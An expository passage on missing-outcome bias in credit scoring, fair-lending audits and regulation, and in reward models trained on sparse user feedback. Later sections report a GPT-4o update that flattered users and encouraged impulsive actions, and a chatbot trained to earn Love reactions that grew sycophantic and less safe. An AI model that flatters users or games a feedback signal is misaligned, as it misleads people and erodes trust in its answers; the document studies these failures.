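A simulation can score a model on everyone in the dataset, but the dataset may not include everyone who applied. The LendingClub data contain loans that investors funded, and the FICO data describe existing bank clients, so people whom those institutions turned away are missing. A real lender once accepted everyone the simulated lender rejects, and these people may be much better risks than those whom real lenders turn away. The simulations could therefore misjudge both the harm from filtering and the cost of exploring. Researchers can avoid this problem by using synthetic data, but then they have to invent the applicants.

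The researcher also decides why outcomes go missing. In most of these simulations, the lender acts only on recorded features and sometimes chance, so no loan officer rejects people for reasons missing from the file. Keswani and colleagues imitate biased human decisions in their starting data by choosing the first labelled cases according to their true outcomes. Their lender's later decisions, however, use only recorded features and chance. Scarone and Baeza-Yates start with a random sample of borrowers, which few real lenders have. In the FICO simulation, a default lowers the borrower's score by exactly one step, and a different rule could change which policy looks fairest after 10,000 decisions.

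The datasets can also have problems. In the 2025 paper, models predicted default with 97% accuracy on the LendingClub data and about 78% on the other lending platform's data. Predicting default that well from an application alone is implausible, so some of the LendingClub features may record what happened after the loan began. A simulated lender that used those features would have information that real lenders don't have when they decide whether to make a loan.

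### Whether lenders should experiment on applicants

The main argument for exploration is that refusing to explore also harms people. In the example of recent immigrants, the lender turns away 70 reliable borrowers every year and never learns that they would have repaid. Lee and colleagues argue that the model's uncertainty about applicants from a group with a history of exclusion should not count against them.

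Lee and colleagues also describe objections to random approvals. Two people with the same file can get different answers, which may break anti-discrimination law in some places. If the lender has a fixed budget, a loan made to gather data replaces one to someone the model expected to repay. Customers may not accept chance as a fair way to decide. The benefits can also arrive late. In one earlier simulation they cite, policies with random approvals did not overtake a fixed rule until the 50th round. They consider exploration especially hard to justify in areas such as criminal justice and employment.

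Exploration may also hurt the borrowers it is meant to help. Scarone and Baeza-Yates describe people who get loans they can't repay as "benefited", yet count these loans as a cost to society, alongside wrongful refusals. In the FICO simulation, a default makes the borrower less likely to get credit later. The lender can't know beforehand whether the experiment is worthwhile. If 70% of the immigrants would repay, ten test loans lead to about three defaults and could give the whole group access to credit. If only 40% would, about six of the ten borrowers default, and the lender learns that its policy was right.

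A cap on defaults doesn't settle this, because it applies to the lender's loans as a whole. In the example with a 15% cap, all 50 of the unfamiliar borrowers could default without breaching the cap, and they could all come from one disadvantaged group. Keswani and colleagues' fairness rule for exploration could increase that group's share of the risk, because it selects people partly by group membership in order to learn about neglected groups faster. A lender could reduce the harm by making the test loans small or by not reporting defaults to credit bureaus. But repayment depends on the terms of a loan, so the results would be weaker evidence of how the same people would repay an ordinary loan.

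## Audits of lenders that see only their approved borrowers

Someone auditing a lender for discrimination usually has every applicant's file but repayment records only for approved borrowers, who are rarely a random sample of applicants. The files are enough to calculate the adverse impact ratio, a common measure that divides one group's approval rate by another's. A low ratio may mean that the lender discriminates, or that a larger share of the first group's applicants are bad risks. An outcome test is meant to distinguish these explanations by comparing how approved borrowers in each group repaid.

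### Why default rates can mislead

A simple outcome test can wrongly suggest that a lender discriminates against a group or favours it. If a lender holds one group to a stricter standard, the members it approves should be unusually safe, so the test treats a low default rate among a group's approved borrowers as a sign of discrimination and a high rate as a sign of favouritism. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and the lender knows everyone's true risk.

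| Risk of default | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80 | 20 |
| 6% | 0 | 50 |
| 9% | 20 | 30 |

If the lender approves everyone with a default risk below 10%, it treats the groups alike, but on average 3.4% of approved borrowers in group A and 6.1% of those in group B will default. An auditor who compared these rates would think the lender had been too lenient with group B.

Now suppose the lender refuses the 30 people in group B with a 9% risk but still approves the 20 in group A with the same risk. This discriminates against group B, but group B's default rate only falls to 4.9%. That is higher than group A's, so the lender still appears to favour group B.

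Statisticians call this problem inframarginality. The stricter standard affects people near the cut-off, whereas the average also depends on borrowers whose approval was never in doubt. Comparing the riskiest approved borrowers, who have a 9% risk in group A and a 6% risk in group B, would reveal the discrimination, but an auditor often can't tell which borrowers were close to the cut-off.

### Comparing returns at an online lender

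Returns can be better evidence if the lender sets each borrower's interest rate according to risk. Suppose it makes one-year loans, wants to earn 8% on average, and gets nothing back from defaulters. It must charge 10.2% to someone with a 2% risk of default and 18.7% to someone with a 9% risk. It expects to earn 8% from both, so a group's mix of risks does not affect the average return on that group's loans. If the lender mistakes a 6% risk for a 9% risk, it charges 18.7% and earns 11.6% on average. Unusually profitable loans to one group therefore suggest that the lender overcharged its members.

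In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) applied this test to 79,251 three-year personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019. Software made all the approval and pricing decisions. US law restricts lenders from collecting borrowers' race and gender, so the platform estimated race from surnames and addresses, and gender from first names.

The researchers pooled all the payments in each group and calculated the internal rate of return, the annual discount rate at which the repayments are worth the same as the money lent.

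| Borrowers | Default rate | Average interest rate (APR) | Annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Hispanic | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 19.1% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |

Hispanic borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, but they also paid higher interest, and the returns on the two groups' loans were similar. The platform would seem to have favoured Hispanic borrowers if judged by default rates alone. Black borrowers paid about the same interest as Hispanic borrowers but defaulted more often, so their loans earned less. Women defaulted less often than men but paid almost the same interest.

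The platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, so equal returns are not quite the right standard. But that aim doesn't explain the gaps, because Black and male borrowers were among the riskiest groups, and accurate pricing should have made their loans slightly more profitable than others.

Coots and colleagues attribute the gaps at least partly to miscalibration, meaning predicted risks that were systematically too high or too low. The platform withheld its risk scores, so they trained a substitute model on the same input data. The substitute underestimated default risk for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. The platform's interest rates showed the same pattern. Among people who paid the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women slightly less often than men.

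Adding race and gender to the substitute model corrected these errors but raised its AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667. A developer who looked only at AUC would hardly have noticed the errors, even though they affected the prices whole groups paid. The researchers estimate that the corrected model would raise Black borrowers' average interest rate by 0.8 percentage points and lower their approval rate by about 3 points. For men, the rate would rise by 0.3 points and approvals would fall by about 0.5 points. A lender could not legally use such a model, because US law prohibits basing credit decisions on race or gender.

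### What the returns leave out

Coots and colleagues point out that a lender could refuse a random subset of minority applicants, offer fair terms to the rest, and still pass their test. In the earlier example, refusing half of group B at random would leave the same mix of risks in the other half. Their default rate would still be 6.1% on average, and with accurate pricing their loans would still earn 8%. Coots and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to pricing.

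Refusals based on a faulty score can reverse the apparent direction of the error. Suppose 100 people in one group each have a true risk of 9%. The model gives 50 of them a risk of 6% and the other 50 a risk of 20%, and the lender refuses anyone above 10%. It charges the 50 approved borrowers too little and earns 4.6% on their loans instead of 8%. An auditor who sees only these borrowers would correctly find that the lender underestimated their risk. But the model's average prediction for all 100 people was 13%, so it overestimated the group's risk, and the lender refused 50 people who should have qualified.

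The study gives no evidence that this happened at the platform, but outcomes from funded loans cannot rule it out. The study found that the model underestimated risk for Black borrowers, which may not be true for all Black applicants. The estimated changes in approval rates are also uncertain, because they concern applicants, while the models' default data came only from funded loans.

Applicants also affect who ends up in the data, because they can decline offers. In a second dataset of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, only 14.7% of approved applicants accepted an offer. If men and Black applicants were more likely to hold out for a good deal, their loans would be less profitable even with accurate risk scores. Coots and colleagues estimated the returns if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first requested, and the gaps in returns between groups remained. However, that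 estimate also relies on a model trained on people who borrowed.

An auditor could check approval rates as well as returns. Refusing half of group B at random would halve its approval rate, which the auditor would see in the adverse impact ratio. The auditor would still need other evidence, such as random approvals, to show that the people refused were good risks.

### How lenders search for fairer models

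Lenders also audit their own models, often before using them. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about this work in the US. When tests show that a model affects groups differently, many firms look for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that performs about as well with smaller gaps between groups.

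Most interviewees described drop-one analysis, in which a firm removes one input at a time, retrains the model, and checks the results. Some thought this no longer worked for complex models. Many firms avoid newer methods because they fear that using data on race or gender during development would itself count as illegal discrimination. A few firms train thousands of models and choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1% to 2% of the original's.

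Other firms accept no loss of performance. One interviewee described modellers who would keep a model that scored 0.50 on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, a measure of how well a score separates defaulters from repayers, even if a fairer one scored 0.49. The same person asked why firms that let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it would not accept a similar loss to reduce disparities. Some firms measure performance by AUC or plain accuracy, while others forecast the loss in dollars.

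Black and colleagues do not report whether these comparisons include rejected applicants. All of the measures require outcomes, so a firm that has not estimated outcomes for rejected applicants can calculate the measures only for borrowers. But a fairer model may differ from the current one mainly by approving people the lender used to refuse.

In the running example of 1,000 applicants, suppose the current model is right about 500 of the 600 borrowers and a fairer alternative is right about 494. A firm that accepts no loss would reject the alternative, and one with a tolerance of 1% to 2% might adopt it. If the models also disagree about 40 of the 400 rejected applicants, the alternative could be anywhere from 4.6 points less accurate to 3.4 points more accurate across all applicants. Neither firm knows whether it is giving up accuracy or gaining it. (The test by Liu and colleagues can sometimes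 prove that an alternative is better without the missing outcomes.)

Drop-one analysis can make this problem worse if the lender used the dropped input to choose its borrowers. Outcomes may then be missing not at random, as they were for the earlier lender that left court judgments out of its new model. A test on borrowers may show no loss of accuracy even if the retrained model underestimates the risk of the people the lender refused.

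At one firm, staff compare a model's predictions for each group with the past default rates of borrowers from that group. If the model doesn't widen the historical gap between groups, the firm considers the fair-lending risk low. This benchmark depends on whom the lender approved in the past, so it cannot show whether the lender was right to refuse the others.

Black and colleagues interviewed no one from smaller financial institutions, and they do not claim that their sample is representative. They conducted the interviews before recent changes in US regulation.

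### US rules on disparate impact

Interviewees said regulators' examinations motivated this work more than the risk of lawsuits did. US regulators have since withdrawn much of that pressure. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, used to recognize disparate impact, a doctrine under which a lending practice could be illegal if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even without intent to discriminate. A lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that a less discriminatory practice could not meet as well.

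The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, removed this doctrine in April 2026, effective July 21. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) concludes that the Act does not authorize disparate-impact liability. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the agency had already told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement.

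Intentional discrimination is still illegal, and the Supreme Court recognizes disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. It has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also allows them. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that fair-housing groups and two companies sued over the new rule in May 2026 but did not ask the court to suspend it during the case. The final brief is due on January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed a second lawsuit on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

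Neither the old doctrine nor its removal settled whether a lender should compare models on borrowers or on all applicants. Regulation B comes closer to an answer in its conditions for scoring systems that use an applicant's age. The Federal Reserve's version, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), requires data from "creditworthy and noncreditworthy applicants who applied for credit", but a lender doesn't know which of the applicants it refused were creditworthy.

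The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* suggests two ways for a lender to check that its credit scoring system still works. It can calculate the delinquency rate for each range of scores in its loan portfolio, or it can compare recent applications with those it used to validate the system. The second check includes refused applicants, but only the first uses outcomes, and those come only from borrowers. A lender could therefore do both without learning how accurate its system is for the people it refuses.

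### The EU's accuracy requirements

The EU's AI Act classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and their providers must state that level and how they measured it in the instructions for use. The article does not specify the population on which accuracy must be measured. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for credit-scoring systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

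Article 10 requires training and test data to be sufficiently representative and to have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. A credit model is used on applicants, so a provider would find it hard to justify testing it only on approved borrowers.

However, the article does not explain how to test a model on people whose outcomes nobody observed. A provider might reweight its borrowers, simulate outcomes for rejected applicants or approve a random sample of applicants. The choice of method could greatly change the accuracy it reports, as it did on Monedo's data.

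## Observed practice: how feedback is filtered before a reward model learns from it

A chatbot developer learns whether a user was satisfied with a response only if the user gives feedback, much as a lender learns whether an applicant will repay only if the loan is approved. The reward model predicts satisfaction as the lender's scorecard predicts repayment. But the lender decides which applicants to approve, whereas users decide whether to give feedback. The developer rarely knows their reasons, which makes it harder to correct statistically for missing feedback.

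The unlabelled share is also much larger. Suppose users rate 1% of responses, and a reward model correctly predicts 90% of those ratings. Without further assumptions, its accuracy on all responses could be anywhere from 0.9% to 99.9%.

### Where the comparison with lending fails

A developer can often fill in a missing preference by paying a rater to compare the same responses. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) assumes a price of $0.50 per comparison in a budgeting example. A lender, by contrast, has to risk a loan to find out whether an applicant would repay it. However, the rater may not share the opinion of the user who gave no feedback. The rater may have to guess whether the code ran or the advice helped, which the user knows.

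Repayment is also a single fact, while people can disagree about which response is better. If 60% of users prefer response A to response B, a model that predicts A will be right for 60% of them, and no model can do better without knowing something about the individual user. Low accuracy may therefore reflect disagreement among people. A developer could raise accuracy without improving the model by testing only on comparisons where people agree.

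Finally, training a chatbot on the reward model changes which responses need scoring, because the chatbot learns to produce responses that score highly, including those the reward model overrates. A lender that overrates a group of borrowers learns this from their defaults, but a chatbot developer discovers an overrated type of response only if people who dislike it say so. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) dealt with the changing responses by collecting fresh feedback and retraining about once a week (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

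### Which responses people see, and who judges them

In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed the public documents of six model families to find out how developers collect preferences. In the project by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, hired workers wrote messages to a chatbot and chose which of two replies to continue with. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI asked workers to rank four to nine responses to each prompt. Most of those prompts came from its customers, and OpenAI left out any longer than 1,000 tokens (word fragments).

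In both projects, people judged only responses that the companies' models had produced. Other responses had no chance of getting a label, like applicants below a lender's strict cut-off. The reward model has to extrapolate to them, and it may need to do so often once training changes how the chatbot writes.

The companies also selected the raters. OpenAI hired about 40, partly by testing whether their rankings agreed with those of its researchers. About half were in Southeast Asia, and three-quarters were under 35. Anthropic's raters were all in the US, and 68% were white. Anthropic favoured the most prolific raters and did not screen them for agreement. Choosing raters who agree with one another makes their preferences easier to predict, so a reward model can score better on their labels without predicting other people's preferences any better.

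Chalkidis found much less information about later models. Google and Alibaba did not say in their models' documents whether they filtered their preference data.

### Meta's "Love" reactions

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a response to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About 0.1% of responses get one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts, labelling each response 1 if it had a heart and 0 if not.

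The zeros are correct labels for predicting hearts, but they would be poor labels for satisfaction, because most satisfied users don't react. Treating them as dissatisfaction would repeat the mistake of the lender that read its placeholder zeros as defaults. If only satisfied users leave hearts, then:

chance of a heart = chance the user is satisfied × chance that a satisfied user reacts

Suppose a piece of working code satisfies 90% of users, and one in 2,000 satisfied users leaves a heart. A warm goodbye satisfies 80%, and one in 200 satisfied users leaves a heart. Although the goodbye satisfies fewer people, it is about nine times as likely to get a heart (0.4% against 0.045%).

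Hearts from Meta's users were concentrated in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and often came at the end of a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Users tended not to give hearts even to appropriate refusals, so the reward model sometimes penalized them. The model was also poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual responses.

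The reward model predicted hearts well. It had an AUC of 0.85 on later conversations, and across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. Neither test measures satisfaction, and the evidence about that is weaker. People who gave hearts to a larger share of responses on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, but this doesn't show that earning more hearts makes users stay.

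Han and colleagues then trained versions of the chatbot to earn more hearts, while also rewarding helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Responses containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

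The 28% increase amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 responses. The chatbot became more cheerful, and both new versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. In safety tests, the violation rate rose from 11.4% to just under 13% for both new versions.

The researchers report results by conversation type but not by user group. If one group was as satisfied as another but left fewer hearts, the reward model could underrate the responses that group liked. The study's figures cannot show whether this happened.

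Han and colleagues also tested whether a reward model can learn from ratings of single responses. They took Anthropic's public comparisons, removed one response from each pair, and labelled the other as preferred or not. Accuracy was only about 3% lower than with training on full pairs. However, the removed labels were missing completely at random, so the result may not hold for feedback that users choose to give.

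### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

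OpenAI blamed the ratings only in part. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, among other things, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI initially assessed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account measures how much the ratings contributed.

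The problem also got through testing. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its other evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update.

The measures in its user trials included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had used for training. If people who like flattery give more thumbs-up ratings, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial. The same problem arose in the earlier example of the loan officer with private information.

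OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when metrics looked good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for users who wanted to give feedback. That could reveal problems sooner, but volunteers may not be typical users.

### Comparisons that developers discard

Developers also filter comparisons after people make them. Bai and colleagues let workers say how strongly they preferred a response, then dropped ties and comparisons marked with the weakest preference. Chalkidis describes similar choices by other developers. OpenAI encouraged workers on InstructGPT to mark ties but left the ties out when training the reward model, and Meta removed pairs of similar responses from the data for Llama 3.

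Weak preferences may be little better than guesses, so dropping them from training can be reasonable. But dropping them from the test set makes the task easier. For example, if workers compare 1,000 pairs and have a clear preference in 600, the filtered test set leaves out the other 400.

| Preference | Pairs | Model is right on |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 600 | 540 (90%) |
| Weak | 400 | 220 (55%) |
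| All | 1,000 | 760 (76%) |

A developer that tests only on clear preferences will report 90% accuracy instead of 76%. Unlike a lender, it already has labels for the cases it excluded, so it could report both figures without collecting more.

The choice of training data can also change a chatbot's behaviour without any reward model. In *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026) fine-tuned a language model on example responses chosen by several automatic methods. The resulting models had similar accuracy on tasks but differed sharply in how often they refused requests, how long their answers were and how sycophantic they were.

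### How the treatment of ties changes the scores

Some developers require raters to choose a response even when they have no preference. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, show how this distorts a reward model. They use an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties:

P(A preferred) = e^d / (e^d + θ)

P(B preferred) = 1 / (1 + θe^d)

Here d is the true difference between the scores of A and B, and θ controls how common ties are. The remaining probability is the chance of a tie. If θ is 1, ties never happen, and the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

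Suppose 100 people compare two responses. Fifty prefer A, 20 prefer B and 30 have no preference. These numbers fit the formula exactly if θ is 2 and d is about 0.69. A developer could treat the 30 ties in three ways:

| Treatment of ties | Labels for A and B | Learned difference in scores | Trained chatbot picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include ties in the model | 50 and 20, plus 30 ties | 0.69 | 67% |
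| Make raters pick at random | 65 and 35 | 0.62 | 65% |
| Drop ties | 50 and 20 | 0.92 | 71% |

The last column assumes that the chatbot was equally likely to give A or B before training, and that training follows a standard formula in which a difference of d multiplies the odds of A over B by e^d. Liu, Ge and Zhu prove that random picks always shrink the learned difference. They do not analyse dropping ties, but their formulas imply that it exaggerates the difference.

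Both effects leave A ahead of B, so with enough data, a test of which response scores higher would not detect them. They matter when the developer uses the size of the score difference in training. A difference of 0.62 is right for predicting that 65% of people will choose A when they have to choose, but it is too small as an estimate of the difference in the model that allows ties.

The experimental evidence is limited. Liu, Ge and Zhu trained a very small language model on Anthropic's published comparisons, and its accuracy rose from 53% to 60% when they corrected for random picks between tied responses. But Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had excluded ties and weak preferences from their training data. If they filtered the published comparisons the same way, the improvement probably did not come from correcting random picks on ties.

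The researchers had no human-labelled ties, so they used two language models to find ties in the same dataset of more than 160,000 comparisons. One found 847 and the other found 3,553, so what counts as a tie evidently depends a great deal on the judge.

### Keeping the labels that models agree with

A newer kind of filter removes labels that look wrong. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected 40 million comparisons from public datasets, many of them labelled by language models. Their process was roughly as follows:

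1. People checked a small share of the comparisons, using search engines and other tools.
2. The researchers trained a "gold" reward model on the human-checked labels only. They trained another on labels from language models, which had seen similar human-checked examples.
3. They kept other comparisons if the original label agreed with the gold model and with either the second reward model or a panel of language models.
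4. They set aside the rest, and in some experiments swapped the labels and used those comparisons too.

Filtering left 26 million comparisons. A reward model trained on these averaged 85.8% across seven benchmarks, and adding comparisons with swapped labels raised the average to 88.6%. In an earlier experiment, training on 12 million extra unfiltered comparisons had produced no improvement.

The researchers also asked people to judge samples of the filtered data. People agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of those it had swapped. The paper does not report how many comparisons they checked. When two older reward models did the filtering instead, the figures were 71% and 60%.

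If the 86% and 92% rates applied to all 40 million comparisons, the original labels would have matched human judgement on about 59% of them. Keeping 26 million labels and swapping the other 14 million would raise that to about 88%. Much of the problem in these data would then be wrong labels rather than missing ones.

However, a filter based on agreement can't always tell a wrong label from a minority opinion. Suppose 60 people prefer response A and 40 prefer response B, and the filtering models all favour A. The filter keeps the 60 labels for A and either discards the other 40 or swaps them to A, so every label in the filtered data favours A. A reward model that picks A will then score 100% on these data, although only 60% of the people preferred A.

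Models can also agree with one another because they share a bias. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied four reward models trained on an earlier Skywork dataset, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues started from and then checked. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote responses to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more like a list, and asked three people to judge each pair.

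The reward models disagreed with the majority in about 39% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than guessing. The pairs were designed to reveal such biases, so 39% is not an error rate for ordinary comparisons. The training data are a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one response was structured, for example as a list, it was labelled as better 65.5% of the time.

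The new Skywork models seem to have reduced this problem. On the hardest part of a benchmark that tests whether style outweighs substance, accuracy rose from 49% for an earlier model to 87% for a new one of the same size.

### What accuracy on a benchmark means

Bharadwaj and colleagues also gave reward models extra training to make them less sensitive to style. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but their scores on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, stayed about the same, so a developer who looked only at RewardBench would have missed the improvement.

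RewardBench contains pairs of responses, one of them labelled as better. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version in which a reward model usually has to score the one correct response above three wrong ones. Guessing is then right 25% of the time instead of 50%. A model with an independent 90% chance of ranking the correct response above each wrong one would succeed on about 73% of these prompts.

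The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from real conversations that earlier tests had not used. Malik and colleagues started with around 3,000 prompts and kept those whose answers they could verify. For factual questions, they used a response only if two language models gave the same judgment of its accuracy. For safety, they were conservative about cases where users might disagree on what a chatbot should do. This filtering makes the labels more reliable, but the score is less informative about questions on which people or models differ.

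One section, called Ties, has 102 questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one correct answer over another. Some later studies leave this section out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for instance, does so because its method requires a single best response.

The overall score weights all six sections equally, regardless of size. The best reward model in the paper, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, averages 84.7% on the five sections other than Ties. Counting every prompt equally would raise this to about 89%, because the model does best on the largest section. Neither figure measures its accuracy on real conversations, which may have a different mix of tasks.

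The same model's results vary widely between tests:

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| RewardBench | 96.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 84.1% |
| Preferences collected by its developers | 81.2% |
| Human preferences in a 2024 benchmark | 77.3% |

The 2024 benchmark comes from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, which found that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse chatbots. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80% to above 90% did not reliably improve results on other benchmarks.

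Malik and colleagues report a better link between scores and performance for RewardBench 2. The correlation is strong when a chatbot writes several responses and the reward model picks the best. The scores are also a useful guide for training a chatbot, but they are not enough to choose a reward model. Results can be much worse if the reward model and the chatbot come from different model families.

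A reward model can also fail to improve a chatbot from its own model family. In the Skywork experiments, an older Llama-based reward model scored 93% on RewardBench. Training a Llama chatbot with it lowered the chatbot's average on four benchmarks from 33.2 to 31.6, while training a Qwen chatbot with it raised the average from 40.0 to 45.9.

### Values that reward models keep from pretraining

A reward model starts as a language model pretrained on huge amounts of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of language model affects the values the reward model favours. They gave ten leading reward models, each based on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer.

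Llama-based reward models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "friends". When one developer trained a reward model of each kind on the same preference data, the Gemma-based one scored versions of "Love" highest and the Llama-based one scored versions of "Freedom" highest. The researchers found the same difference in the original language models before any preference training.

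They then trained their own reward models on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, using the same data and settings for both families. More data narrowed the gap, and it seemed to take about 100,000 comparisons to largely remove it. But reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after that many. A large gap between Llama and Gemma also remained in a pair of reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because the training method was designed to preserve more of the original language model.

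Christian and colleagues varied the total amount of feedback. They did not study feedback that is missing for particular users or topics, and most of their evidence comes from one-word answers. Still, their results suggest that where feedback is scarce, a reward model's scores may depend heavily on the language model it started from. This can happen even with a large dataset, because the dataset may contain very little about a particular subject.

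Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons, of which 200 concern conflicts between family duty and personal freedom. A random test set of 5,000 would contain about ten of these. Two reward models could favour opposite responses in all ten, and this would make their overall accuracy differ by at most 0.2 percentage points.

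## Experiments on correcting reward models for missing feedback

A chatbot developer whose users rarely give feedback can try to correct statistically for the missing opinions, as lenders do for rejected applicants. Researchers usually test these corrections by hiding some of the labels in a complete dataset, as they do when simulating lenders. In both cases the researchers decide which labels go missing, so a correction for missing feedback may succeed only because the simulated users behave as the correction assumes.

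### Learning from copied responses

A user who copies a chatbot's answer probably liked it. Developers can collect such implicit feedback cheaply, but it contains no clear sign of disapproval, because a user who copies nothing may still be satisfied. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose ImplicitRM, a method for training a reward model on this data.

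They assume that a user copies a response only if the user is satisfied (Y* = 1) and also inclined to act (T = 1), so the recorded feedback is Y = Y* × T. This is the lender's equation from the start, with T in place of Z. The difference is that a lender knows which applicants it accepted, while the developer never sees T. A response that nobody copied could belong to any of three hidden groups:

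| Satisfied? | Inclined to act? | Copied? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| No | No | No |

ImplicitRM estimates how likely each uncopied response is to belong to each group:

1. A pretrained language model, which stays fixed throughout, converts each prompt and response into a list of numbers.
2. Two small networks use these numbers. One estimates the chance that the user is satisfied, and the other estimates the chance that the user is inclined to act.
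3. A copied response counts as fully satisfying. The method divides each uncopied response among the three hidden groups according to the two estimates.
4. Both networks train on these divided labels, and the process returns to step 2.

Suppose the current estimates for a response are a 60% chance that the user is satisfied and a 50% chance that a satisfied user copies it. The user would then copy it 30% of the time, be satisfied without copying it 30%, and be dissatisfied 40%. If the user did not copy it, the chance that they were satisfied is 30/70, or 43%. Naive training, which treats every uncopied response as unsatisfying, would use zero.

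Wang and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets, using ratings of helpfulness in HelpSteer, GPT-4's overall scores in UltraFeedback, and the severity of any harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. They converted these ratings into yes-or-no labels for satisfaction, simulated the copying, and tested each reward model on complete labels. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average.

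| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Simple propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM did much better than naive training, but its lead over the best alternative was only 0.03 to 0.05. Most of the methods that came close were from positive-unlabelled learning, which deals with data that has some confirmed positives but no confirmed negatives.

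Propensity weighting, which gives more weight to feedback that users were unlikely to leave, did worse than naive training on HelpSteer, although its average absolute error was slightly lower. Wang and colleagues explain that they had to treat uncopied responses as negatives because such methods need explicit positive and negative labels. Weighting can correct the mix of cases in the data, but it doesn't remove the false negatives. The comparison on the other two datasets is less clear because the paper's squared errors for this method imply R² values of about 0.20 and 0.70, which are higher than the values it reports.

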